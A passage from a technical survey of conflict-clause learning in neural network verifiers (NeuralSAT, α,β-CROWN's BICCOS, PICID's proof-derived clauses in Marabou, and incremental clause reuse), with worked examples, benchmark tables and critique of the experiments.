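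α,β-CROWN uses the same family of bounds as NeuralSAT, also on a GPU, but at that time it did not learn clauses. It still proved more UNSAT queries than NeuralSAT in every group, including all 60 of the hard ones. Clause learning was therefore not necessary for networks of this size, though fast bounds may well have been. Duong and colleagues never changed NeuralSAT's bounds while keeping the rest of the tool the same, so how much the bounds contributed is unknown. α,β-CROWN also had settings tuned for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT had no such tuning.

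### Parallel search and stable neurons

The first version of NeuralSAT explored one node at a time. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, extended it to process many nodes in parallel, up to 4,000 in their experiments. After each split, the verifier puts both phases into a pool of open nodes, so it never backtracks or backjumps. At the end of each round, it collects the clauses from all conflicts and uses them for unit propagation in the next round. The query is UNSAT when the pool is empty.

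The other addition, stabilisation, tries to fix phases without splitting. At selected nodes, the verifier uses mixed-integer programming to compute tighter bounds for up to 64 unfixed ReLUs that have a bound close to zero. For the query y ≤ −0.5 on the shared example, a must be at least 0.5. The mixed-integer program encodes a as an exact ReLU, so the lower bound on its input rises from −2 to 0.5, which fixes a as active.

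Stabilisation resembles Marabou's iterative propagation, but it continues during the search and uses the phases chosen so far. If the solver runs out of time, the search carries on. Stabilisation fixed the most ReLUs early in the search, when fixing a ReLU saves the most work.

Duong and colleagues tested the additions on 51 UNSAT queries over MNIST networks, with a 15-minute limit. Timeouts count as 900 seconds in the averages. Every configuration uses clause learning.

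| Configuration | Queries solved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Original NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

Parallel search added 10 queries by itself and 32 when combined with stabilisation. The two work well together because stabilisation narrows the tree, so each parallel round covers a larger share of it. Restarts added 3 queries without stabilisation and 10 with it. The gains from restarts and the 20 queries in the earlier experiment are the best available evidence that NeuralSAT's clauses help, although they also include the effect of trying a new order.

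The original version of NeuralSAT solved only 4 of the 51 queries despite its learned clauses, while α,β-CROWN solved 40 without any. The extended version solved 48, but its lead over α,β-CROWN is less certain because the selection of queries works against α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB. Duong and colleagues had removed all queries that either of these two verifiers could solve within 200 seconds, but not those that NeuralSAT could solve quickly.

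### Later versions and competition results

NeuralSAT came second in the 2024 verification competition. Its developers credited that year's improvement to stable neurons, parallel search and restarts, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

*NeuralSAT*, a 2025 tool paper by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes two further changes. For networks with many outputs, such as image classifiers with 100 classes, the verifier now handles several output conditions at once and uses looser bounds that need less memory. For small fully connected ReLU networks, it first tries to solve the whole query by mixed-integer programming and starts its own search only if that fails.

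They reran the 2024 competition's benchmarks on one machine, with 500 seconds per query:

| Verifier | UNSAT | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, tuned for each benchmark | 1,298 | 982 |
| NeuralSAT, 2025 | 1,296 | 981 |
| NeuralSAT, 2024 | 1,201 | 973 |
| α,β-CROWN, default settings | 892 | 954 |

The two changes added 95 proofs, and neither involves clause learning. The paper does not test the tool with clause learning switched off. Duong and colleagues stress that engineering may matter as much as new algorithms, and the gap of 406 proofs between the two α,β-CROWN configurations supports this view. That gap is also the best argument for NeuralSAT, which nearly matched the tuned version without tuning for individual benchmarks.

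*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks NeuralSAT fourth of 13 tools in the regular track, with 1,725.5 points against 2,344.0 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. It lists 94 of NeuralSAT's results as incorrect or missing a counterexample.

### Conflicts as cutting planes

α,β-CROWN itself now learns from conflicts through BICCOS, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The linear constraints that BICCOS derives from closed branches are cutting planes, which tighten the relaxation without excluding any real solution. If a branch closes with one set of ReLUs active and another set inactive, the sum of the phase variables z over the active set minus the sum over the inactive set can be at most the size of the active set minus 1. For a conflict with r and s active and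 t inactive, this gives z_r + z_s − z_t ≤ 1. The constraint excludes a false solution with z_r = z_s = 0.9 and z_t = 0.1, where the left side is 1.7, even if the search has not split on any of the three ReLUs. BICCOS also builds many shallow search trees before the main search, because a conflict from one tree can tighten the bounds in another. An earlier version of α,β-CROWN took its cutting planes from a general integer programming solver, which often found none in time on large networks. The measured gain from BICCOS is modest: on the two sets of large image networks described earlier, it increased the number of proved queries by about 5% and 4%.

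## PICID: conflict clauses read off proofs in Marabou, 2025–2026

To learn a short clause, a verifier must identify the decisions that closed the branch. Planet and DeepCDCL do this by solving more linear programs, while NeuralSAT's bound propagation does not identify them. But when the simplex algorithm finds that a linear program has no solution, its computation already provides a proof, which usually involves only some of the bounds. PICID, a verifier built on Marabou, turns such proofs into conflict clauses. Its developers posted a first version in March 2025, and by September 2026 they had revised it to also output a complete proof of each UNSAT result.

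### Proof vectors

Marabou's developers first wanted these proofs so that users could check UNSAT results. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but without a proof, users have to trust an UNSAT result, and rounding errors in verifiers can lead to wrong answers. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, therefore extended Marabou to produce proofs that a separate, much simpler program can check.

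The proof for a closed branch is a proof vector, a list with one number for each equation in the query. The checker multiplies every equation by its number and adds up the results. All the equations have zero on the right-hand side, so this gives a single equation

c1·t1 + c2·t2 + … + cn·tn = 0

where the t's are the variables of the query. The checker then works out the largest value the left-hand side can take. It uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If the result is below zero, the left-hand side can never equal zero, so the branch contains no solution. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that a proof vector exists whenever the linear program has no solution.

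For the shared example, let i_a and i_b be the inputs of the two ReLUs, and let s_a and s_b be the differences between their outputs and inputs, which are never negative. The equations are:

1. 2·x1 − i_a = 0
2. x1 − x2 − i_b = 0
3. b − a − y = 0
4. a − i_a − s_a = 0
5. b − i_b − s_b = 0

Suppose the verifier is checking the query y ≤ −0.5 and has decided that b is inactive and then that a is inactive. One proof vector is (0, 0, −1, 0, 0), which reverses the signs in equation 3 to give a − b + y = 0.

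| Term | Bound used | Largest value | Where the bound comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a ≤ 0 | 0 | the decision that a is inactive |
| −b | b ≥ 0 | 0 | true of every ReLU output |
| y | y ≤ −0.5 | −0.5 | the query |

The sum is at most −0.5, so it cannot be zero. The table omits the decision about b because the proof never uses the bound b ≤ 0.

### How simplex produces the vectors

Simplex obtains new equations only by adding multiples of old ones. For each current equation, Marabou records the multiple of each original equation that went into it. When a current equation contradicts the bounds, its recorded multiples are the proof vector.

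Marabou tightens bounds thousands of times during a search, and many of these steps turn out to be irrelevant. Storing a separate proof for each step would take too much memory, so Marabou instead keeps two vectors per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound. Suppose b is active, so i_b ≥ 0. Equation 2 gives x1 = i_b + x2 ≥ 0, and equation 1 then gives i_a = 2·x1 ≥ 0. To justify the bound on i_a, Marabou stores the combination of equations 1 and 2 that yields i_a = 2·i_b + 2·x2. This justification doesn't refer to the intermediate bound on x1, so it stays the same size however many steps led to it.

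Some bounds follow from the ReLU itself and not from any combination of the linear equations. For example, if i_b ≤ 0, then b ≤ 0. Marabou stores each such step as a lemma with four parts: the starting bound, the bound derived from it, the rule that connects them, and a proof vector for the starting bound.

In an ACAS Xu test by Isac and colleagues (2022), producing proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time on the 113 UNSAT queries. The checker rejected 77 of about 1.46 million proofs of closed branches, and 97 of the 113 queries had no rejected proofs. Isac and colleagues had to turn off the bound-tightening methods that did not yet support proofs. They also pointed out that the proofs could be used for clause learning.

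### From a proof to a clause

The clause algorithm in *PICID* starts from the proof vector of a closed branch.

1. Combine the equations and list the bounds that the proof uses.
2. Ignore every bound that comes from the query itself.
3. For every bound that comes from a decision, add the opposite phase to the clause.
4. For every bound that comes from a lemma, put the lemma on a list.
5. Remove the lemmas that the proof can do without.
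6. Repeat the procedure on the proof vector of each remaining lemma, using only bounds that are older than the lemma.

Each lemma has a number that shows when Marabou derived it. Step 6 always moves to older lemmas, so the procedure must end.

In the example above, the only bound from a decision is a ≤ 0, so the clause is "a is active". Planet's elastic filter found the same clause by solving two linear programs, whereas PICID only has to look up where three bounds came from.

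The UNSAT query y ≥ 0.25 shows why the algorithm needs step 6. Suppose the verifier first decides that a is inactive. Equation 3, b − a − y = 0, then gives a contradiction, because b ≤ 0, a ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.25 make the left-hand side at most −0.25. None of these bounds comes directly from a decision, but b ≤ 0 comes from a lemma whose cause is i_b ≤ 0. The proof vector for i_b ≤ 0 combines equations 1 and 2 into i_b = i_a/2 − x2, and uses x2 ≥ 0 from the query and i_a ≤ 0 from the decision about a, so the clause is again "a is active".

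The solver now sets a to active and next decides that b is active. This time the proof vector is (−1, 2, 1, 1, −1), and the combined equation is

−i_b − 2·x2 + s_b − s_a − y = 0

The decision about b supplies two of the bounds, i_b ≥ 0 and s_b ≤ 0. The others, x2 ≥ 0, s_a ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.25, hold from the start. With these bounds, the left-hand side is at most −0.25. The proof does not use the phase of a, although a is active at this point, so the clause is "b is inactive". With b inactive, equation 3 gives another contradiction that depends on no decision, so the query is UNSAT.

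PICID can also use bounds that hold only in part of the search tree. DeepCDCL's filter can use only the root bounds, which are sometimes too loose to reproduce a conflict. PICID traces each tightened bound back to the decisions it depends on and includes them in the clause, so the clause remains valid throughout the tree.

### Removing unneeded lemmas

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used in steps 4 to 6, which was meant to make Marabou's proofs smaller. Marabou stores lemmas as soon as it derives them, and most never contribute to a contradiction. Keeping only the lemmas that some closed branch depends on, directly or through other lemmas, reduced the average ACAS Xu proof from 302,021 proof vectors to 59,231.

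Even a lemma that a proof uses may be unnecessary, because many contradictions have room to spare. The largest value of the combined equation only has to be negative, and its distance below zero is the margin. If a variable has coefficient c and a lemma lowered its upper bound from u0 to u, dropping the lemma raises the largest value by c × (u0 − u). The procedure drops the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops before their total effect uses up the margin. (As printed, it also drops a lemma that would use up the margin exactly. For a closed branch, this would leave a largest value of 0, which is not a contradiction.)

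In the proof for y ≥ 0.25 with a inactive, the margin is 0.25. The lemma lowered the upper bound of b from 1 to 0, so dropping it would raise the largest value by 1, and the proof has to keep it. For the query y ≥ 1.5, the same proof would have a margin of 1.5. Without the lemma, the largest value is still −0.5, and no decision remains in the proof. The query is therefore UNSAT whatever the phases are. (Marabou would notice this at the root anyway, because b is never more than 1.)

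This procedure provably keeps the smallest possible number of lemmas for each proof vector, but that need not give the smallest proof overall. Suppose the margin is 1 and a proof uses two lemmas with effects of 0.5 and 0.6, so only one can be dropped. If another part of the proof needs the first lemma, it is better to drop the second. Isac and colleagues (2025) therefore do not drop lemmas that are already used elsewhere. With all these steps, the average ACAS Xu proof shrank to 52,890 vectors. Dropping the lemmas with the most dependencies first gave proofs of almost the same size.

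A proof with few lemmas can still give a long clause, because one lemma may depend on ten decisions while three others all depend on the same one. The procedure also doesn't remove decisions that the proof doesn't need. If the bound b ≤ 0 in the query y ≥ 1.5 had come from a decision, the clause would be "b is active", although the proof works without that bound.

The 2025 version of *PICID* describes a way to remove decisions as well. It takes some phases out of the clause, restores the looser bounds, and recomputes the largest value with the same proof vector. If the value is still negative, the shorter clause is valid. This check requires only a sum, whereas an elastic filter would solve a linear program, but it misses any shorter clause that would need a different proof vector. The method tries to remove the latest decisions first, because a clause over early decisions prunes the tree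 closer to the root.

### How CaDiCaL and Marabou work together

PICID leaves the logical search to CaDiCaL, a satisfiability solver, and the arithmetic to Marabou. CaDiCaL has one Boolean variable per ReLU and handles the clauses. The two programs communicate through IPASIR-UP, a standard interface for connecting a satisfiability solver to another program.

1. CaDiCaL reports each phase it sets, whether by a decision or by unit propagation. Marabou fixes that ReLU and tightens the bounds.
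2. CaDiCaL requests any further phases that now follow. Marabou runs its solver and returns them one at a time.
3. If Marabou finds a contradiction, it derives a conflict clause from the proof and passes it to CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL jumps back to an earlier level, and Marabou restores the bounds and phases that held there.
4. If there is no contradiction and some phases are still open, CaDiCaL requests the next decision from Marabou.
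5. Once every ReLU has a phase, Marabou checks whether a solution with those phases exists.

CaDiCaL can also request the reason for a phase that Marabou returned in step 2. It needs these reasons to trace a conflict back through a chain of propagations. In the shared example, making b active forces a to be active. The stored justification, i_a = 2·i_b + 2·x2, depends only on the decision about b, so the reason is the clause "b is inactive or a is active". PICID constructs such a clause on request, whereas DeepCDCL records one every time bound tightening fixes a phase.

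For step 4, PICID combines VSIDS with Marabou's existing heuristics. It scores each literal (a ReLU paired with a phase) and picks the one with the highest score. The score therefore determines both which ReLU to split and the direction of the split.

This division of labour is common in SMT solvers but rare in neural network verifiers. It lets PICID benefit from improvements to CaDiCaL without changes to the clause handling. Another advantage is that CaDiCaL already produces its own proofs.

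### One proof from two solvers

A complete proof has to show that every learned clause is correct, which Marabou's proof vectors establish, and that the clauses together rule out every activation pattern, which CaDiCaL's log establishes. PICID translates the vectors and the log into Alethe, a standard proof format for SMT solvers.

In Alethe, the bounds for a proof vector must be written out explicitly. For the first conflict in the shared example, the proof adds the inequalities −a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and −0.5 − y ≥ 0 to the equation a − b + y = 0. The variables cancel, leaving the contradiction −0.5 ≥ 0.

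An existing checker, Carcara, can then check the whole proof with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but its code is much smaller than PICID's, and other programs can translate Alethe proofs into the proof assistant Isabelle. The proofs cover only the simplified query that Marabou produces during preprocessing, so Carcara would not detect an error in that simplification.

### Results against proof-producing Marabou

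The main comparison is with a version of Marabou that outputs proofs in the same format. It uses four sets of queries:

- **ACAS Xu:** the usual 180 queries.
- **CERSYVE:** 20 queries on small networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems.
- **SafeNLP:** 1,080 queries on whether small changes to a sentence can alter how a network with 128 ReLUs classifies it.
- **MNIST:** 540 queries on fully connected digit classifiers.

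In the September 2026 text of *PICID*, the tool is 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on UNSAT queries, depending on the benchmark. On SAT queries, it ranges from 0.66 times as fast, a slowdown, to 2.9 times as fast. On MNIST, it solved 209 UNSAT queries, compared with Marabou's 165, but only 25 SAT queries, compared with Marabou's 36.

An earlier version of the paper has slightly different figures, with speedups of 2.5 to 6 on UNSAT queries and 0.56 to 4.2 on SAT queries. The tables below come from that version. The first table gives the number of queries solved, as SAT/UNSAT.

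| Benchmark (queries) | Marabou | PICID | PICID, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 40 / 84 | 41 / 98 | 45 / 109 |
| CERSYVE (20) | 10 / 8 | 9 / 9 | 9 / 10 |
| SafeNLP (1,080) | 576 / 204 | 626 / 249 | 635 / 267 |
| MNIST (540) | 37 / 166 | 30 / 212 | 63 / 200 |
| All (1,820) | 663 / 462 | 706 / 568 | 752 / 586 |

Running on a single thread, PICID solved 149 more queries than Marabou, 106 of them UNSAT. All but one of the additional UNSAT results came from three benchmarks with quite different networks, so the gain does not depend on one kind of query.

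The SAT results are less consistent. PICID solved 50 more SAT queries than Marabou on SafeNLP but seven fewer on MNIST, where it also took almost twice as long on the queries that all the configurations solved. VSIDS may be part of the reason, since it directs the search towards ReLUs that recently caused conflicts, which helps to close branches but does not necessarily lead to a counterexample. On SafeNLP's SAT queries, the average time rose only from 0.95 to 1.18 seconds.

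The SMT solver cvc5, which can also produce Alethe proofs, solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours. In the September 2026 comparison, NeuralSAT solved 180 ACAS Xu queries and PICID solved 137. NeuralSAT can produce proofs too, but they are much less detailed, and checking them requires repeated calls to an integer programming solver. PICID therefore advances verification with detailed proofs, but users who only want an answer will get one more often from NeuralSAT.

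### Parallel solving and the time to check proofs

In parallel mode, PICID uses Split-and-Conquer, and each worker runs its own copy of CaDiCaL and Marabou. All workers write to one proof file, and at the end one of them adds the steps that combine the subquery results. Workers do not simplify their subqueries any further, because the Boolean variables must mean the same thing in every part of the proof.

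The second table gives average times in seconds for UNSAT queries that all three configurations solved.

| Benchmark | Solving: Marabou | Solving: PICID | Solving: parallel | Checking: Marabou | Checking: PICID | Checking: parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 647 | 256 | 147 | 566 | 173 | 329 |
| CERSYVE | 253 | 90 | 56 | 272 | 80 | 200 |
| SafeNLP | 115 | 19 | 9 | 232 | 50 | 70 |
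| MNIST | 336 | 58 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 24 |

Checking PICID's proofs takes about a fifth to a third as long as checking Marabou's. This matters because checking can take as long as solving, and on SafeNLP it takes longer.

Parallel mode reduces solving time on every benchmark but makes the proofs slower to check. With proof checking included, the total time is longer than on a single thread for all four benchmarks, rising from 429 to 476 seconds on ACAS Xu, for example. The developers suspect this is because the workers do not share clauses, so several may prove the same fact separately. They plan to let workers exchange clauses together with their proofs.

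The lack of sharing may also explain why parallel mode solved 12 fewer UNSAT queries on MNIST than a single thread. Splitting the query still helped find counterexamples there, with 63 SAT results compared with 30 for the single thread. In Marabou's 2020 experiments, input splitting similarly produced fewer proofs but more counterexamples on MNIST.

### Wrong answers and incomplete proofs

On one CERSYVE query, Marabou found a counterexample but PICID returned UNSAT. A verifier without proofs would have given no warning of this error, but PICID leaves a hole in its proof wherever it detects that rounding errors have made a step unreliable. The holes in this proof mark the parts of the search that PICID may have closed wrongly.

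Clause learning makes rounding errors more serious. In a plain tree search, a false contradiction caused by rounding closes one branch. If the verifier learns a clause from it, the clause can also rule out solutions in other branches. Every clause in PICID comes with its own proof, so the checker can find the faulty one.

Carcara confirmed 510 of the 568 UNSAT results that PICID produced on a single thread, which is 99.2% of the checks that finished. Three other proofs had holes and one was invalid. The remaining 54 checks, nearly a tenth of the total, ran out of time or memory, and most of these were from SafeNLP.

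### Which part of PICID produces the gain

Unlike the Marabou baseline, PICID learns clauses, chooses splits partly by VSIDS, and uses CaDiCaL for the logical search. No experiment in *PICID* or its 2025 version separates the effect of the learned clauses from that of the new decision rule. The 2025 version compares different kinds of clause, but always with VSIDS. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the clauses and returning to Marabou's old branching rule, or by updating the VSIDS scores after each conflict and then deleting the clause.

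Smaller proofs could also be why some of the additional queries were solved. Isac and colleagues (2025) tested their proof minimisation without clause learning on the same 180 ACAS Xu queries, with 16 GB of memory and a five-hour limit.

| Version of Marabou | SAT | UNSAT | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proofs | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| Lemmas without dependents removed | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
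| Proof vectors minimised as well | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |

Removing unused lemmas alone added 25 UNSAT results, because Marabou no longer ran out of memory. PICID solved 14 more UNSAT queries than its baseline. The experiments used different proof formats, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But if PICID's baseline kept its unused lemmas, the memory saved by removing them could explain a gain of that size on ACAS Xu.

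Proof minimisation is a less likely explanation for the speedups. In the minimisation experiment, removing unused lemmas made solving about 13% slower on the ACAS Xu queries that every version solved. PICID was 2.5 times as fast as its baseline on such queries. Unless writing shorter proofs saves much time, most of that speedup must come from the clauses, the decision rule or CaDiCaL.

The baseline may also be weaker than the Marabou that most people use. Wu and colleagues (2024) note that proof production works with only some of Marabou's features. DeepSoI is Marabou's default search procedure, but *PICID* never mentions it, so it is unclear whether the baseline used it. In the 2020 experiments, Marabou solved 141 ACAS Xu queries on one core without producing proofs, slightly more than PICID's 137, although the hardware and settings were different. The developers distribute PICID's code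 on Zenodo, a research repository, so others could run the missing comparisons.

In one experiment in the 2025 version, clause learning had nearly the opposite effect. The experiment used the NAP benchmark, whose queries concern patterns of active and inactive neurons. The table gives the number of queries solved.

| Scenario | Result | Marabou with clause learning | Marabou | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
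| 1 | SAT | 37 | 47 | 188 |
| 2 | SAT | 396 | 239 | 506 |
| 3a | SAT | 612 | 408 | 156 |
| 3b | UNSAT | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,018 |

Clause learning raised the number of SAT queries solved from 694 to 1,045. (All of NeuralSAT's SAT results came from its adversarial attack rather than its search.) Both versions of Marabou solved 1,020 UNSAT queries, but clause learning raised the average time from 10 seconds to 430. If plain Marabou can settle a query in ten seconds, learned clauses can save little repeated work. The clause-learning version may also have lacked features that do not support proofs, and losing a fast bound-tightening method could easily explain the slowdown on queries this simple.

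## Reusing conflict clauses across related queries, 2026

Verifiers normally discard their learned clauses at the end of a query, even though many applications send a long series of queries about the same network. For example, to find out how much an image can change before a network misclassifies it, a program repeats the query with different sizes of change. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to keep the conflicts from one query for later ones. Swisa and Katz's trained policy also draws on earlier queries, but it learns which splits to prefer, whereas a clause rules out part of the search with certainty.

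### When a clause stays valid

A clause that holds for one query can be false for another. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore define when a new query is a refinement of an old one:

- Both queries concern the same network.
- The old query allows every input that the new one allows.
- The old query looks for every output that the new one looks for.

If a combination of phases is impossible in the old query, it is also impossible in any refinement. The proof is by contradiction.

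1. Suppose the new query has a solution x with that combination of phases.
2. The old query allows x as an input, because its input region contains the new one.
3. The network is the same, so x produces the same output and puts every ReLU in the same phase.
4. The old query looks for that output too, so x solves the old query with the same combination of phases, which was supposed to be impossible.

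In the shared example, the clause "a is active" holds for the query y ≤ −0.5 and for its refinement y ≤ −1. But it fails for y ≤ 0, because any input with x1 ≤ 0 makes a inactive and gives y = 0.

Reusing the clause there could produce a wrong answer. Suppose the new query requires y ≤ 0 and also narrows x1 to [−1, −0.1]. Every input is then a counterexample, and a is inactive for all of them. With the old clause, the verifier would find a contradiction at the root and return UNSAT. The new query is not a refinement because its output region has grown, even though its input region has shrunk.

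A larger input region can invalidate a clause in the same way. The clause "b is inactive or a is active" relies on x2 ≥ 0. If x2 could be −1, the input (−0.5, −1) would make b active and a inactive.

### The incremental algorithm

Elsaleh and colleagues use CaDiCaL, the satisfiability solver that PICID also uses, but Marabou's own tree search stays in charge. For each new query:

1. Collect the conflicts from all earlier queries that the new one refines, and load them into CaDiCaL as clauses.
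2. At each node of the search tree, let Marabou tighten the bounds. Pass CaDiCaL every phase fixed so far, whether by a split or by the bounds.
3. If these phases contradict the clauses, close the node.
4. Otherwise, fix any further phases that follow from the clauses by unit propagation.
5. If the node is still open, continue the ordinary search.
6. Whenever Marabou closes a branch, record the combination of phases as a new conflict for later queries.

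Tightening the bounds before the check helps the clauses apply sooner. A refined query often has a smaller input region, so its bounds fix more ReLUs. A clause over ten ReLU phases may then take effect after four or five splits.

Elsaleh and colleagues also gave Marabou a way to add constraints and later remove them without re-encoding the network, a feature the developers of Marabou 2.0 had planned. This saves some time even if no clause is reused.

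### Why whole-trail clauses are useful here

The recorded conflicts can include decisions that did not contribute to the contradiction. Clauses made from the whole decision trail prune nothing within a single tree search, but the search for a new query starts a new tree at the root and may repeat the same decisions.

Suppose Marabou starts the query y ≤ −0.5 by making b inactive and then a inactive. The branch closes, and Marabou records the clause "a is active or b is active". It then makes a active, finds the counterexample (0.3, 0.7) and stops. The next query is y ≤ −1. If Marabou makes b inactive again, the clause immediately forces a to be active, so no second split is necessary. (As before, bound tightening would do the same in so small a network.)

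Trail clauses save more work when the earlier search finished a subtree. Suppose it made p active and closed every branch below that decision after a hundred splits. Each resulting clause is long, but together they imply that p cannot be active. If the new search makes p active, CaDiCaL can detect the contradiction from the clauses alone, and Marabou avoids repeating the hundred splits.

If the new search splits on different ReLUs, a long clause may never apply. Shorter conflicts would help. Elsaleh and colleagues leave them to future work, although *PICID* already derives shorter clauses from proofs.

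Reusing conflict clauses helps only when the earlier query ended with a counterexample or ran out of time. If that query was UNSAT, every refinement of it is also UNSAT, so no search is needed.

### How the order of queries limits reuse

The robustness radius of an image is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. Elsaleh and colleagues approximate it by binary search. A SAT result lowers the upper limit on the radius, and an UNSAT result raises the lower limit. A query with a smaller radius refines one with a larger radius, so the verifier can reuse clauses from larger-radius queries in smaller-radius ones, but not the reverse.

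Later queries cannot reuse clauses from the proofs that contain the most conflicts. Once Marabou has proved that a radius of 0.04 is safe, the search tries only larger radii, and none of those queries can reuse the proof's clauses.

Timeouts make the order less regular. If the radius lies between 0 and 0.08 and every query times out, the procedure tries 0.04, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.01, in that order. The query at 0.02 can inherit clauses from the one at 0.04, the query at 0.06 from neither earlier query, and the query at 0.01 from all three.

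Trying the radii in descending order would make every query a refinement of the one before it. But at steps of 0.001, searching this range could take 80 queries, compared with about seven for a binary search without timeouts, and better reuse would rarely make up for the extra queries.

Clauses are easier to reuse with input splitting. When a query times out, the procedure cuts the widest input range in half, and each half is a refinement of the original query. Each half therefore inherits all the clauses from the queries it came from, but the two halves cannot share clauses with each other. For example, if the verifier cuts x1 at 0 for the query y ≤ −0.5, it can learn "a is inactive" in the left half, but that clause would exclude every counterexample in the right half.

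### Results on three tasks

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without reuse on three tasks:

- **Robustness radius:** find the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 MNIST images, on a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs.
- **Input splitting:** verify a controller that docks a spacecraft. The first attempt at each query has 5 seconds, and each further level of splitting has 1.5 times as long as the one before, up to 1,200 seconds in total.
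- **Sufficient features:** for images of traffic signs, find a set of pixels that determines the network's decision whatever values the other pixels take, and from which no pixel can be removed.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method behind the docking queries. The method trains a second network, called a certificate, alongside the controller. The certificate assigns a number to each state of the spacecraft. If the number falls by at least a fixed amount at every step, the spacecraft must eventually reach its goal. A verifier looks for states where the number does not fall by that amount, and the training procedure adds them to its data and trains again. Mandal and colleagues used a controller with two layers of 20 ReLUs and a certificate with two layers of 30. The state has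 only four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity, so the queries suit input splitting.

Elsaleh and colleagues ran this procedure and collected 680 queries. They excluded 189 that Marabou solved without splitting, since reuse could not affect them. In the traffic sign task, they likewise kept only the 70 of 1,000 images for which at least one query that could pass clauses to another had produced a conflict.

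| | Robustness radius | Input splitting | Sufficient features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the comparison | 1,000 | 491 | 70 |
| Solved without reuse | 160 | 489 | – |
| Solved with reuse | 185 | 491 | – |
| Average time without reuse (s) | 315.6 | 84.1 | – |
| Average time with reuse (s) | 233.5 | 43.9 | – |
| Speedup | 1.35 times | 1.92 times | – |
| Average number of pixels, without / with reuse | – | – | 848.5 / 844.2 |
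| Conflicts recorded per task | 107.4 | 7.9 | 92.1 |
| Prunings and implied phases per task | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

(The last row combines the nodes that inherited clauses closed with the phases that they fixed.)

Input splitting gained the most from reuse. In Marabou's Split-and-Conquer mode, the work on a subquery that times out is lost, but here both halves of the subquery can reuse its conflicts. The 189 easy queries were left out, but each took at most 5 seconds, so including them would still give a speedup of almost 1.9. The two timeouts without reuse account for at most 2,400 of the roughly 19,700 seconds saved.

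On the robustness task, reuse helped Marabou find the radius for 25 more images, but more than 800 of the 1,000 remained unsolved. Reuse makes hard queries somewhat faster, but not enough to solve those that are far too difficult for the verifier.

### Why the sufficient-feature task gained least

Both versions ran for a limited time and returned the smallest set of pixels they had found. With reuse, the average set was only 0.5% smaller. During the first 20 seconds or so, the two versions did about equally well, and the one without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead. After that, the version with reuse found smaller sets sooner.

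The order of the queries is part of the reason. The procedure starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free groups of them. Suppose it tries to free pixels 1 and 2 together and fails. The next query frees only pixel 1, so its input region lies inside the previous one and it can reuse the clauses. But if the procedure later frees pixels 1, 3 and 4, neither earlier region contains the new one, so the clauses can't be reused. Testing the pixels one at a time would allow even less reuse, because no query would refine an earlier one.

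The group tests and the network both come from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024). In that paper, testing groups of pixels instead of single pixels cut the average time on this network from 1,313 to 394 seconds for changes of up to 1% in each pixel. This is a much larger gain than clause reuse achieved on any of the three tasks.

Conflict clauses also have little search to prune on this network. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* lists ReLUs in only one of the network's layers, which has 20 neurons, so there are at most about a million activation patterns. For 93% of the images, Marabou settled the relevant queries without recording any conflicts.

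Some of the reuse may come from repeated queries. In the published pseudocode, if the procedure fails to free pixels 1 and 2 together but then frees pixel 1 alone, it next tests whether it can also free pixel 2, which repeats the failed query. When this test fails, the procedure runs it once more before marking pixel 2 as necessary. Inherited clauses speed up these repetitions, but storing the earlier answer would avoid them, at least when the query had found a counterexample.

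### Few prunings and large savings

On all three tasks, only a small share of the recorded conflicts had any effect. Marabou recorded about 5 conflicts for every pruning or implied phase in the input-splitting task, 13 in the robustness task and 40 in the traffic sign task. The tasks with fewer conflicts per pruning or implied phase also gained more.

The savings per effect are surprisingly large. On the robustness task, reuse saved 82 seconds per image with 8.2 prunings and implied phases, or about 10 seconds for each. On the input-splitting task, it saved 40 seconds with 1.7, or about 24 seconds for each. (Elsaleh and colleagues give the 1.7 per task in one place and per attempt in another. If it is per attempt, each effect saved less.)

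Pruning one large subtree near the root can easily save that much. An implied phase can also change which ReLUs Marabou splits on next and lead to a better tree by chance. Some of the time saved may come from not encoding the network again, if the version without reuse had to do so. Running the new version with an empty set of clauses would separate these effects.

The checks probably take little time. A hundred clauses is a tiny problem for CaDiCaL, while tightening the bounds requires a pass through the whole network. Davis and Wu also run a satisfiability check at every node in Marabou, using rules from trial splits, and describe its overhead as negligible. On ACAS Xu, this check closed an average of 8 nodes in 729 attempts per query, or about 1%. That rate is acceptable only because a failed check takes so little time. Elsaleh and colleagues attribute the slow start on the traffic sign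 task to the work of recording conflicts, so on easy queries even a small overhead can outweigh the benefit.

### Reusing the search tree

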